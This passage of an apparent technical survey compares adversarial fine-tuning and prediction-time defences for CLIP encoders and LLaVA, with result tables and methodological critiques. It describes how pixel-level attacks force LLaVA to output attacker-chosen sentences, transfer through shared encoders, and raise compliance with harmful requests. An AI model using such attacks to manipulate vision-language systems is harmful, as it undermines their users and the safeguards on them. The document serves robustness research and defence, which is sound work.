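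With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean images. Only stronger noise moved the attacked images' embeddings disproportionately far. Xing and colleagues call the attacked images "falsely stable" and attribute this to the attack having pushed the image into a region where nearby inputs have similar embeddings.

Small noise did little to restore the correct answers. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets was 2.70%, and adding one sample of random noise of up to 4/255 raised it only to 3.86%. When the attack budget was also 4/255, accuracy stayed below 0.1%. This test used a single noisy prediction at a low noise level, so it does not show how randomised smoothing with a large σ would perform. Still, it means that matching predictions on slightly noisy copies of an image are poor evidence that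 the image is safe, because the model may give them all the same wrong class.

Xing and colleagues used this unusual stability to detect suspicious images. If small noise moves an image's embedding too little, their method searches for a perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible, then classifies the altered image. With this counterattack limited to 4/255, average accuracy under the 1/255 attack rose to 39.17%, while average clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. The drop was larger on clean ImageNet photographs, from 59.69% to 49.39%. The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not the defence, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed around the defence could get past it.

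## Training on optimised perturbations

The counterattack by Xing and colleagues leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so the user has to run a search on every suspicious image. With adversarial fine-tuning, the developer does the searching during training instead, and the finished model needs only one pass per input.

### The search and the update

For images *x<sub>i</sub>* with correct answers *y<sub>i</sub>*, the training objective is:

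$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner step searches for the perturbation that maximises the loss, usually by projected gradient descent, and the outer step updates the weights θ to minimise that loss. The search restarts for every batch because a perturbation that caused an error before an update may no longer do so afterwards.

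Each search step takes a forward pass through the model and a backward pass to find the gradient with respect to the pixels. Updating the model's weights takes one more pair of passes. With *K* search steps, training therefore needs about *K* + 1 pairs per image, while ordinary fine-tuning needs one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, which is consistent with the ten search steps they used on CIFAR-10.

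Fewer search steps make training faster. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, timed the fine-tuning of a small CLIP encoder on TinyImageNet. An epoch took 234 seconds on clean images and 551 seconds with TeCoA on attacked images. The paper reports two search steps in one place and ten in another, but training on attacked images took only about 2.4 times as long, which is consistent only with two.

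Using more steps to optimise each perturbation can be worthwhile if training is short. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports that TeCoA's developers used two steps for ten epochs. Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results with ten steps for two epochs. Their method also needs less computation, with 22 pairs of forward and backward passes per training image instead of 30. The optimiser changed too, so the extra steps may not account for all of the improvement. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their two epochs on ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

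### TRADES: searching for disagreement

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, which combines this kind of search with a consistency loss. It is based on dividing a model's errors into parts.

Robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Leaving the input unchanged also counts as staying within the budget, so every input that the model already gets wrong belongs to this share. The remaining cases are inputs that the model gets right until a perturbation changes its prediction. No input can belong to both groups, so the shares add up. With ŷ for the predicted class and δ limited to the budget:

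$$\underbrace{\Pr[\exists\,\delta:\hat y(x+\delta)\neq y]}_{\text{robust error}} = \underbrace{\Pr[\hat y(x)\neq y]}_{\text{ordinary error}} + \underbrace{\Pr[\hat y(x)=y,\ \exists\,\delta:\hat y(x+\delta)\neq\hat y(x)]}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

Boundary error takes its name from the decision boundary, which these inputs lie close enough to cross. Once the clean prediction is right, only its stability matters, and a consistency loss can train for stability without the label. TRADES therefore uses cross-entropy to reduce ordinary error and a divergence to reduce boundary error:

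$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(y_i,p_i) + \lambda\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)\Big]$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the output for the clean image and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the output for the perturbed one. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, so their λ is the inverse of the one used here. They prove that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on robust error for two classes, and call the extension to more classes a heuristic.

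One training step works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean image to get *p*.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image. The gradient of the divergence is zero where *p* and *q* are equal, so a search that started at the clean image would not move.
3. Change the image *K* times in the direction that raises KL(*p*‖*q*), and return it to the budget each time.
4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the clean image plus λ times the divergence.

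Zhang and colleagues give cross-entropy as one suitable loss between the two outputs, while *THAT* (2021), a paper on a rival method, states that TRADES uses KL divergence for problems with many classes. The choice affects only the model update, where minimising cross-entropy also encourages confident predictions. It doesn't affect the search for a perturbation, because the two losses differ only by the entropy of *p*, which stays constant while the image changes.

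The table splits the errors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). All figures are percentages, and the boundary error is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Ordinary error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency under Gaussian noise | 94.64 | 0.15 | 5.36 | 94.49 |
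| Adversarial training on labels | 87.30 | 47.04 | 12.70 | 40.26 |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 | 11.36 | 39.50 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 15.08 | 28.31 |

Stability training, which Jeong and Shin also tested, enforces consistency under Gaussian noise without searching for adversarial perturbations. Its accuracy under attack was almost zero, so nearly all the benefit of the consistency loss here depended on the search. Raising λ from 1 to 6 reduced boundary error by 11.2 points and increased ordinary error by 3.7 points. When the attack used 1,000 PGD steps instead of 20, the accuracy of the model with λ = 6 fell only to 56.43%.

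The two errors can conflict. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in bands of width ε. A classifier that reproduces the bands has no ordinary error, but a change of at most ε can move any input into a band with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary error but is wrong half the time. The errors conflict because the distance between the classes is smaller than the perturbation budget. Photographs of a cat and a truck differ by far more than 8/255 per pixel, so the example doesn't prove that image classifiers must lose clean accuracy to become robust.

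Boundary error includes only inputs that the model gets right, but the KL term in TRADES also pulls the clean and perturbed outputs together when the clean prediction is wrong, as *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. A later method, MART, treats misclassified examples separately for this reason. *THAT* objects instead that, when there are many classes, those with almost no probability account for most of the TRADES penalty. This is plausible because the second-order approximation of KL divides each squared change in probability by the probability of the class. The problem could matter for CLIP with 1,000 category texts, and even more for a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

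### What the CLIP encoder learns to match

The methods for CLIP all search for damaging pixel changes and train only the image encoder. They differ in the target that the attacked image's embedding is trained to match.

TeCoA trains CLIP to match an attacked image with the text for its correct class. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, compute CLIP's class probabilities for the attacked image and minimise the cross-entropy with the label. They report that accuracy on attacked images rose by an average of more than 31 points over the original CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Training uses only the class names in one dataset, so it can distort the embeddings of anything else. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embedding,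 so fine-tuning can change that length arbitrarily. This does no harm in classification, but it can affect LLaVA, which receives the embeddings without normalising their length.

PMG-AFT, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two KL divergences:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(y,q) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,o) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here *q* is the current model's output for the attacked image, *p* is its output for the clean image, and *o* is the original CLIP's output for the same attacked image. Both divergences put *q* first, so both are reverse KL. The target *o* is questionable because the original CLIP may misclassify the attacked image, particularly early in training, when the two models are nearly identical.

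Wang and colleagues added the terms one at a time. The table gives average accuracy (%) on 16 datasets, with a ten-step PGD attack and a budget of 1/255.

| Loss | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Class text only (TeCoA) | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| + agreement with the original CLIP | 58.28 | 28.44 |
| + agreement with its own clean output | 55.72 | 32.04 |

Training the model to agree with the original CLIP mainly restored clean accuracy. The consistency loss between clean and attacked outputs raised accuracy under attack by 3.6 points and lowered it by 2.6 points on clean images. The attack was probably weak, because the original CLIP kept 17.38% accuracy under it but only 1.74% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT still did better than TeCoA under AutoAttack, with 17.91% against 10.33%, but the paper doesn't repeat the comparison of separate loss terms with that attack.

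They also replaced the KL divergence with other measures. Attacked accuracy was 31.95% with KL on the outputs, 27.23% with L2 distance on the outputs, 24.53% with cosine distance between embeddings and 22.90% with L2 distance between embeddings. These results seem to favour distributional divergences, but L2 and KL have very different scales, and they don't say whether they tuned the weights separately. As described, the method also compares the new embedding with the original CLIP's embedding of the *attacked* image, which is a poor target.

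FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses the original encoder's embedding of the *clean* image instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

It needs no labels and no text. Because the target comes from a frozen copy of the original encoder, the loss also keeps the new encoder's clean embeddings close to the old ones. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this preserves the similarity to any text *t*:

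$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}$$

If an embedding moves by 5% of its length, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 0.10. CLIP multiplies the similarity by about 100 before the softmax, so this bound still allows a class's score to change by 10, which is easily enough to change the prediction.

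Sim-CLIP also needs no text. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, maximise the cosine similarity between the current encoder's embeddings of the clean image, *c*, and the attacked image, *a*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(a,\operatorname{sg}(c)\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(c,\operatorname{sg}(a)\big)$$

The function sg stops the gradient. Hossain and Imteaj use it to prevent collapse, in which the encoder minimises this loss by giving every image the same embedding. But the two terms together give exactly half the gradient of the plain cosine loss, so stopping the gradient cannot prevent collapse by itself. SimSiam, the method that made this technique popular, also has a small prediction network on one side, which Sim-CLIP's formula lacks. Unless the code includes such a network, the encoder probably avoids collapse because it starts from CLIP's weights and trains for only two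 epochs.

Sim-CLIP's criticism of FARE is only partly convincing. Sim-CLIP argues that L2 distance favours similarity between pixels over similarity in meaning, but FARE measures the distance between embeddings. FARE's fixed target also holds the clean embeddings near the values that LLaVA expects, and nothing in Sim-CLIP's loss does this.

DAFT, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, combines FARE's loss with captions. It compares the attacked image's embedding *a* with the text embeddings of its own caption, *t*<sub>+</sub>, and of the most similar wrong caption in the batch, *t*<sub>−</sub>:

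$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAFT}} = \max\big(\cos(a,t_-)-\cos(a,t_+)+0.2,\ 0\big)+\gamma\,\|a-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The caption term is zero only if the right caption's similarity exceeds the wrong one's by at least 0.2. If the similarities are 0.30 for the right caption and 0.25 for the wrong one, the term is 0.15. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and use the whole loss both to search for the perturbation and to update the model.

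| Method | Target for the attacked image | Measure | Annotation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | text for the correct class | cross-entropy | class labels |
| PMG-AFT | class text, original CLIP's output, own clean output | cross-entropy and KL divergence | class labels |
| FARE | original CLIP's clean embedding | squared L2 distance | none |
| Sim-CLIP | own clean embedding | cosine similarity | none |
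| DAFT | caption and original CLIP's clean embedding | cosine margin and squared L2 distance | captions |

PMG-AFT is the only one of the five methods that uses a divergence between two output distributions. TeCoA's cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the label, but it doesn't compare two outputs of a model. FARE, Sim-CLIP and DAFT work with embeddings. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between FARE and PMG-AFT, and describes a newer method, AdvFLYP, that matches both embeddings and predictions.

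### Putting the new encoder into LLaVA

To make LLaVA more robust, a developer can fine-tune a copy of its CLIP encoder with one of these methods and swap it in for the original, without retraining the projector or the language model. This works only if the new encoder gives clean images nearly the same vectors as the original did, because the projector was trained on those vectors. With TeCoA, the developer could retrain the projector on the changed vectors, while FARE is designed to make this retraining unnecessary.

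FARE's loss applies only to the class token, a single vector that summarises the image, but LLaVA uses the vectors for separate parts of the image, taken from the encoder's second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues found that including all the tokens in the loss used more memory and brought no improvement. The evidence that LLaVA keeps its abilities with FARE's encoder is therefore experimental, and a developer should repeat the tests on unperturbed images after replacing the encoder.

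The new encoder was very effective against attacks that force the model to output a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 search steps per image. With the original encoder, LLaVA produced the attacker's sentence every time. With FARE or TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255, it never did, even under attacks of the same size, although zero failures in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. With encoders trained at 2/255, the attack succeeded in 2.0% of cases for FARE and 3.3% for TeCoA. The attack was much less successful with only 500 steps.

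Many models share CLIP's public encoder, so an attacker may not need access to LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues made attacked images for OpenFlamingo, which uses the same encoder, and these images lowered LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5. When LLaVA used the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 instead, it scored 115.9 on the same images. These images are easier to withstand than a direct attack, because they were optimised without the FARE encoder's weights.

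Replacing LLaVA's original encoder with FARE does not protect against harmful requests in the text of the prompt. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. When an attack with a budget of 16/255 altered the images, it complied with 24 with the original encoder and 15 with FARE.

### Classification and question answering under attack

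Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE and their own version of TeCoA on ImageNet with the same settings. For classification, they used two attacks from AutoAttack with 100 steps each. For question answering, they attacked 500 images per dataset with a series of 100-step searches, but computed clean scores on all available items. Each cell gives the scores on clean images, then under attack at 2/255 and at 4/255.

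| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet | 13 other classification datasets | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 / 62.3 / 37.3 | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0 | 66.9 / 33.8 / 21.8 | 24.1 / 12.1 / 8.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 / 46.1 / 16.6 | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 | 31.9 / 14.7 / 9.1 |
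| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 / 60.6 / 44.3 | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 | 20.7 / 12.6 / 9.3 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 / 52.4 / 33.3 | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 15.8 / 10.9 |

FARE's clearest advantage is on clean images outside ImageNet, where it beats TeCoA by about seven points. Under attack, TeCoA is far ahead on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, and slightly ahead on VQAv2 when both encoders were trained at 4/255. FARE leads by 0.5 points on the 13 other datasets at 4/255, but that lead comes almost entirely from PCAM, the tumour dataset. FARE's accuracy on PCAM was about 50% with or without an attack, which a model could score by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the averages under attack are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

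Accuracy can also fall much further on unusual images than it does on average. On EuroSAT's satellite photographs, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% with the original CLIP to 18.3% with FARE trained at 4/255. Keeping embeddings close to the original on ImageNet photographs evidently doesn't keep them close on every kind of image.

For the DAFT paper, Wang and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on COCO, a set of captioned everyday scenes, using ten search steps and a budget of 4/255. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen items per dataset, again with 100-step searches. The table gives averages over 11 classification datasets and four question-answering datasets (VQAv2, OK-VQA, VizWiz and TextVQA), in the same order as before.

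| Encoder | Classification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 55.3 / 2.5 / 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 / 26.9 / 16.5 | 43.0 / 26.1 / 21.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1 / 26.5 / 16.8 | 42.5 / 25.9 / 20.9 |
| FARE | 58.3 / 37.7 / 21.6 | 48.1 / 29.0 / 23.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 / 38.9 / 23.0 | 47.5 / 30.1 / 24.5 |

TeCoA and PMG-AFT do much worse here than FARE, but the training data put them at a disadvantage. COCO has only 80 object categories, and most of its photographs show several objects, so a single class label describes them poorly. With ImageNet training, the gap between TeCoA and FARE under attack at 2/255 was 3.6 points or less on the other datasets, compared with 10.8 points here. The results suggest that label-based training depends heavily on good labels, but they don't show whether KL agreement between outputs is worse than agreement between embeddings.

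DAFT's lead over FARE is small, at 0.9 to 1.4 points under attack, and it scores 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on clean images. A score on 1,000 questions has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. Averaging over datasets reduces this error, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Wang and colleagues also compared settings using the same kind of scores under attack that they report. With γ at 0.2 instead of 0.5, DAFT's classification accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 37.1%, slightly below FARE's.

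Some of the supporting experiments need checking. To show that captions are better than class labels, Wang and colleagues report scores for a version of DAFT that uses labels instead of captions. Its three averages, 26.5 for classification, 26.3 for captioning and 25.9 for question answering, are identical to PMG-AFT's, although PMG-AFT has a different loss. If the scores are actually PMG-AFT's, they don't isolate the effect of captions. On EuroSAT, FARE's score rose from 3.7% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 6.8% at 4/255. The larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so the search at 4/255 must have missed some damaging perturbations or used different images.

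Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. LLaVA with FARE trained at 2/255 scored 53.6 on COCO captioning under a 2/255 attack in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, but 105.2 in Hossain and Imteaj's. Both groups attacked 500 images. Undefended LLaVA also scored higher in Hossain and Imteaj's tests (21.8 against 4.0), so their attack was probably weaker. Sim-CLIP beat FARE in most of their comparisons, for instance by 38.5 to 34.8 on OK-VQA at 4/255, but its scores can't be compared with those reported in the FARE and DAFT papers.

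### Perturbed embeddings and perturbed pixels

Earlier work on vision-language models searched for perturbations in the embeddings. In 2020, Zhe Gan and colleagues introduced VILLA, which applied adversarial training to UNITER in both pre-training and fine-tuning. It perturbed the image embeddings and the word embeddings one at a time. The loss combined a supervised term on clean and perturbed inputs with the KL divergence, in both directions, between the model's outputs on the two. This is similar in structure to TRADES, but Gan and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test questions, not resistance to attacks.

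UNITER received its image features from a separate object detector, which VILLA left unchanged. An attack on the pixels passes through that detector first. Suppose VILLA's training makes the rest of the model tolerate any shift in the image embedding up to a length *r*. This covers a pixel budget ε only if:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\ \le\ r$$

Training on embedding perturbations with a frozen encoder φ does not reduce the left-hand side. If an imperceptible change to the pixels moves the embedding by 6 and the model is robust only to shifts of up to 1, the attack can still succeed. Increasing *r* to 6 may not solve this, because the embeddings of photographs with a different correct answer could also lie within that distance. The same limit applies to the optimised embedding shifts that Cai and colleagues use with frozen encoders.

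FARE also computes its loss on embeddings, but it searches for perturbations to the pixels and trains the encoder to reduce the embedding shift they cause. Developers who perturb only embeddings in training should therefore test the finished model with a pixel attack that uses gradients through the encoder.

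## Balancing clean and perturbed accuracy, and checking the result

Adversarial fine-tuning greatly raised CLIP's accuracy under attack, but it usually lowered accuracy on clean images, especially images unlike those in the training data. A developer therefore has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up and check that the gain under attack is real.

### When the two accuracies conflict

Robust training can make a model discard features that are useful on clean images. Suppose two bird species differ in a faint plumage texture. The texture adds 2/255 to some pixels and subtracts 2/255 from others in one species, and the signs are reversed in the other. Averaged over thousands of pixels, the texture identifies the species almost every time, while beak shape does so only 90% of the time.

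A model that relies on the texture has a clean accuracy of nearly 100%, but its attacked accuracy is close to zero because an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can turn one texture into the other. A model that relies on the beak has clean and attacked accuracies of about 90%, because altering the beak requires much larger pixel changes. Adversarial training leads the model to rely on the beak, which lowers clean accuracy by about ten points.

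Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found signs of this in adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders. Compared with the original CLIP, the first layer of a FARE encoder amplified broad shapes and suppressed fine detail, and the attention step in the next block responded much less to the image. The average cosine similarity between that step's output for a blank white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original.

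Fine-tuning can also distort embeddings that pre-training made useful for many kinds of images. To find where this happens, Nie and colleagues started with the original CLIP and replaced its parts, from the input onwards, with those of a FARE encoder. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, replacing only the first layer raised robustness under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention step of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little.

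On ImageNet, which FARE was trained on, replacing the early layers raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs from outside the training data, both robustness and clean accuracy gradually fell as more layers came from FARE. The changes to the deeper layers therefore seem to have lowered clean accuracy on Flowers102 without making the model more robust. This is only indirect evidence about what would happen if training had left the deeper layers unchanged, because a hybrid of two separately trained networks may behave oddly.

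### When both accuracies rise

Clean and perturbed accuracy can both rise when the model still has something to learn about the task. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Their method, PIRL, uses five instruction templates and searches for harmful shifts in the instruction embeddings. It also penalises the KL divergence between the perturbed and clean outputs, with the gradient stopped at the clean output.

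The table gives accuracy (%) with the usual instruction, then with new templates that have the same meaning. PathVQA and VQA-RAD contain questions about medical images, and MathVista contains math questions about images.

| Training | PathVQA | VQA-RAD | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 / 42.4 | 64.7 / 66.3 | 68.4 / 69.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, one template | 48.1 / 41.4 | 73.5 / 71.2 | 70.1 / 65.7 |
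| Reinforcement learning, five templates | 45.8 / 43.2 | 71.0 / 69.7 | 70.0 / 69.3 |
| PIRL | 49.3 / 48.5 | 72.6 / 73.4 | 68.6 / 68.9 |

On the medical datasets, PIRL raised both clean and perturbed accuracy by at least six points over the untrained model. Much of the gain with the usual instruction came from the medical training questions, since training with one template produced a similar gain. On MathVista, PIRL scored 3.2 points higher than one-template training on new templates but 1.5 points lower on the usual one. A developer should therefore compare a robust model with one fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same data. In a comparison with the untrained model, the gain from new data can hide a loss of accuracy from robust training.

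The search for harmful embeddings may have contributed little. On three sets of exam questions, average accuracy with new templates was 45.1% with the search and 44.4% without it. Tang and colleagues consider this difference too small to be conclusive.

Training a model to ignore misleading sentences does little harm if such sentences are never useful. It may do more harm if real users also add true descriptions, because a model that ignores all added text could miss a helpful remark about where someone took the photograph. The clean validation set should include prompts with true descriptions.

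### The conflict across CLIP methods

In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE on a small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32. All three methods used TinyImageNet for training, and the attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent. STL10 is a set of photographs in ten categories.

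| Encoder | Training budget | STL10 | Average of 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 96.41 / 0.04 | 61.51 / 0.06 |
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 87.40 / 24.10 | 40.23 / 6.48 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 81.69 / 31.91 | 35.57 / 10.15 |
| PMG-AFT | 1/255 | 88.56 / 28.49 | 42.26 / 7.05 |
| PMG-AFT | 4/255 | 84.35 / 35.77 | 37.58 / 10.95 |
| FARE | 1/255 | 91.76 / 10.05 | 50.96 / 1.53 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 89.11 / 17.72 | 46.23 / 3.78 |

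A larger training budget raised attacked accuracy and lowered clean accuracy for all three methods. At each budget, PMG-AFT did better than TeCoA on both measures, so nothing in these results favors TeCoA. FARE had higher clean accuracy than PMG-AFT at the same budget, but lower attacked accuracy. On STL10, however, PMG-AFT trained at 1/255 scored 10.8 points higher under attack than FARE trained at 4/255, and only 0.6 points lower on clean images. Comparing only the 4/255 models would leave out this option.

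The trade-off between clean and perturbed accuracy is more favourable on STL10 than elsewhere. Averaged over all 16 datasets, the models trained at 4/255 lost 15 to 26 points of clean accuracy and gained less than 11 points under attack. The methods can do better with other models and data. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder, a larger model trained on the full ImageNet, had 32.4% accuracy on 13 datasets under attacks of the same size.

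The average clean accuracy in the table for PMG-AFT trained at 1/255 comes from the paper's supplement, because the main results appear to contain a copying mistake. They list the method's clean accuracy on PCAM as 12.87%, identical to its attacked accuracy, while the supplement lists 50.04%. Using the lower figure would reduce the average from 42.26% to 39.93%, below TeCoA's.

### Defences that run at prediction time

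Jiang and colleagues also tested the counterattack by Xing and colleagues and a new version of it called DOC. DOC adds a random direction perpendicular to the gradient the original follows, and averages each step's direction with those of earlier steps. It also adjusts the strength of the counterattack according to how much adding random noise to the image moves the embedding.

On STL10, the original counterattack scored 96.03% on clean images and 51.89% under the same attack, while DOC scored 95.83% and 69.16%. Across the 16 datasets, DOC averaged 58.26% on clean images, a loss of 3.3 points, and 31.02% under attack. The change in clean accuracy varied widely between datasets. It fell from 59.72% to 41.91% on ImageNet but rose from 42.57% to 52.92% on EuroSAT.

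These scores look far better than those from adversarial fine-tuning, but the comparison favours the prediction-time defences because Jiang and colleagues describe no attack adapted to either version of the counterattack. The fine-tuned encoders had no additional defence that required an adapted attack. The counterattack scores are only upper limits, and a suitable attack could lower them considerably.

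The defences probably also ran with different settings in different tests, because their clean accuracy changed with the attack budget, which does not affect clean accuracy. When the budget was 1/255, DOC's average clean accuracy was 59.60% instead of 58.26%, and the original counterattack's was 58.78% instead of 55.63%. A real user would not know the attacker's budget and could not adjust the defence to it.

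### Keeping clean embeddings in place

A developer can limit the damage to clean accuracy by adding a penalty for moving clean embeddings away from their original positions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, gave this penalty its own weight and varied it. They fine-tuned a larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, on 20,000 ImageNet photographs and JPEG versions with quality settings from 30 to 70. Their loss is:

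$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_i')\big)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i),\phi(x_i)\big)$$

Here *x′<sub>i</sub>* is the compressed version of photograph *x<sub>i</sub>*. The weight λ applies to the term that preserves the original embeddings, so a larger λ protects clean accuracy. In the consistency losses described earlier, λ has the opposite role.

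Liu and colleagues measured robustness with the DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of a photograph and its compressed versions. It is at most 1, and it is 0 if all the embeddings are identical. The accuracy column appears to refer to ImageNet.

| λ | DivergenceRadius | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.084 | 68.4 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
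| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31 |

With λ = 0, the embeddings of different versions of the same photograph were almost identical, but accuracy was barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. The encoder had probably collapsed, giving nearly every image the same embedding. Consistency and accuracy conflicted less at the other settings, where reducing λ from 5 to 0.5 brought the embeddings of each photograph's versions closer together but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

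The sweep does not include accuracy on JPEG images after fine-tuning, which a developer would most want to know. We can estimate it roughly because Liu and colleagues found that accuracy falls approximately linearly as the radius grows. Before fine-tuning, accuracy dropped 3.3 points, from 68.4% to 65.1%, at a radius of 0.084. If the drop stayed proportional to the radius, accuracy on JPEG images would be about 64.6% for λ = 0.5, and 65.6% for both λ = 1 and λ = 5.

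On this estimate, λ = 0.5 would make the model worse even on compressed images, because the drop in clean accuracy outweighs the gain in consistency. The estimate is crude because the linear relationship comes from different images processed by one model, rather than from differently trained models. Still, it shows why a smaller distance between embeddings is not enough to justify a setting.

### Changing only the first layers

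Nie and colleagues used their findings about early and late layers to design R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. It blurs the input slightly with a Gaussian filter, which removes some of the fine detail that attacks exploit. It also inserts a fixed signal, called an anchor, into the first transformer block to imitate the attention of a robust model.

A developer can obtain the anchor without any training by running the original CLIP on a white image. Other options are to take it from an existing robust encoder or to optimise it on a small number of attacked images, about 2,000 in the reported experiments. The same anchor then works for every input and task.

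Nie and colleagues report that R-Adapt improves on FARE by 10.8% in clean accuracy and 4.4% in robustness, averaged over 16 classification datasets. FARE trained on 1.28 million images, 640 times as many as R-Adapt. The result suggests that a model can become robust without changes to its deeper layers, but R-Adapt also adds a filter and an anchor, so freezing those layers may not account for the whole improvement. A more direct test of freezing would run FARE's training with only the first layers unfrozen.

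The blur may hurt performance on tasks that depend on small details, such as reading text in a photograph, so a developer should measure clean accuracy on those tasks separately. An attack on the finished model should compute its gradients through the filter and the anchor so that it doesn't waste part of its budget on fine patterns that the blur removes.

### Choosing the weight and the budget

The developer should decide on the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy before training. One way to do so is to estimate the share of real inputs that will be perturbed, π. If robust training costs Δ<sub>c</sub> points of clean accuracy and gains Δ<sub>p</sub> points of perturbed accuracy, it increases the total number of correct answers only if:

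$$\pi\,\Delta_p > (1-\pi)\,\Delta_c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi > \frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_c+\Delta_p}$$

On STL10, PMG-AFT trained at 4/255 has Δ<sub>c</sub> = 12.06 and Δ<sub>p</sub> = 35.73, so it would give more correct answers than the original CLIP only if attackers altered more than 25% of the images. Using the averages over 16 datasets raises this threshold to 69%. Few applications face so many attacks, but a mistake under attack may be much more harmful than an ordinary one. If it is *k* times as harmful, the developer can account for this by multiplying Δ<sub>p</sub> by *k*.

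The procedure is then as follows:

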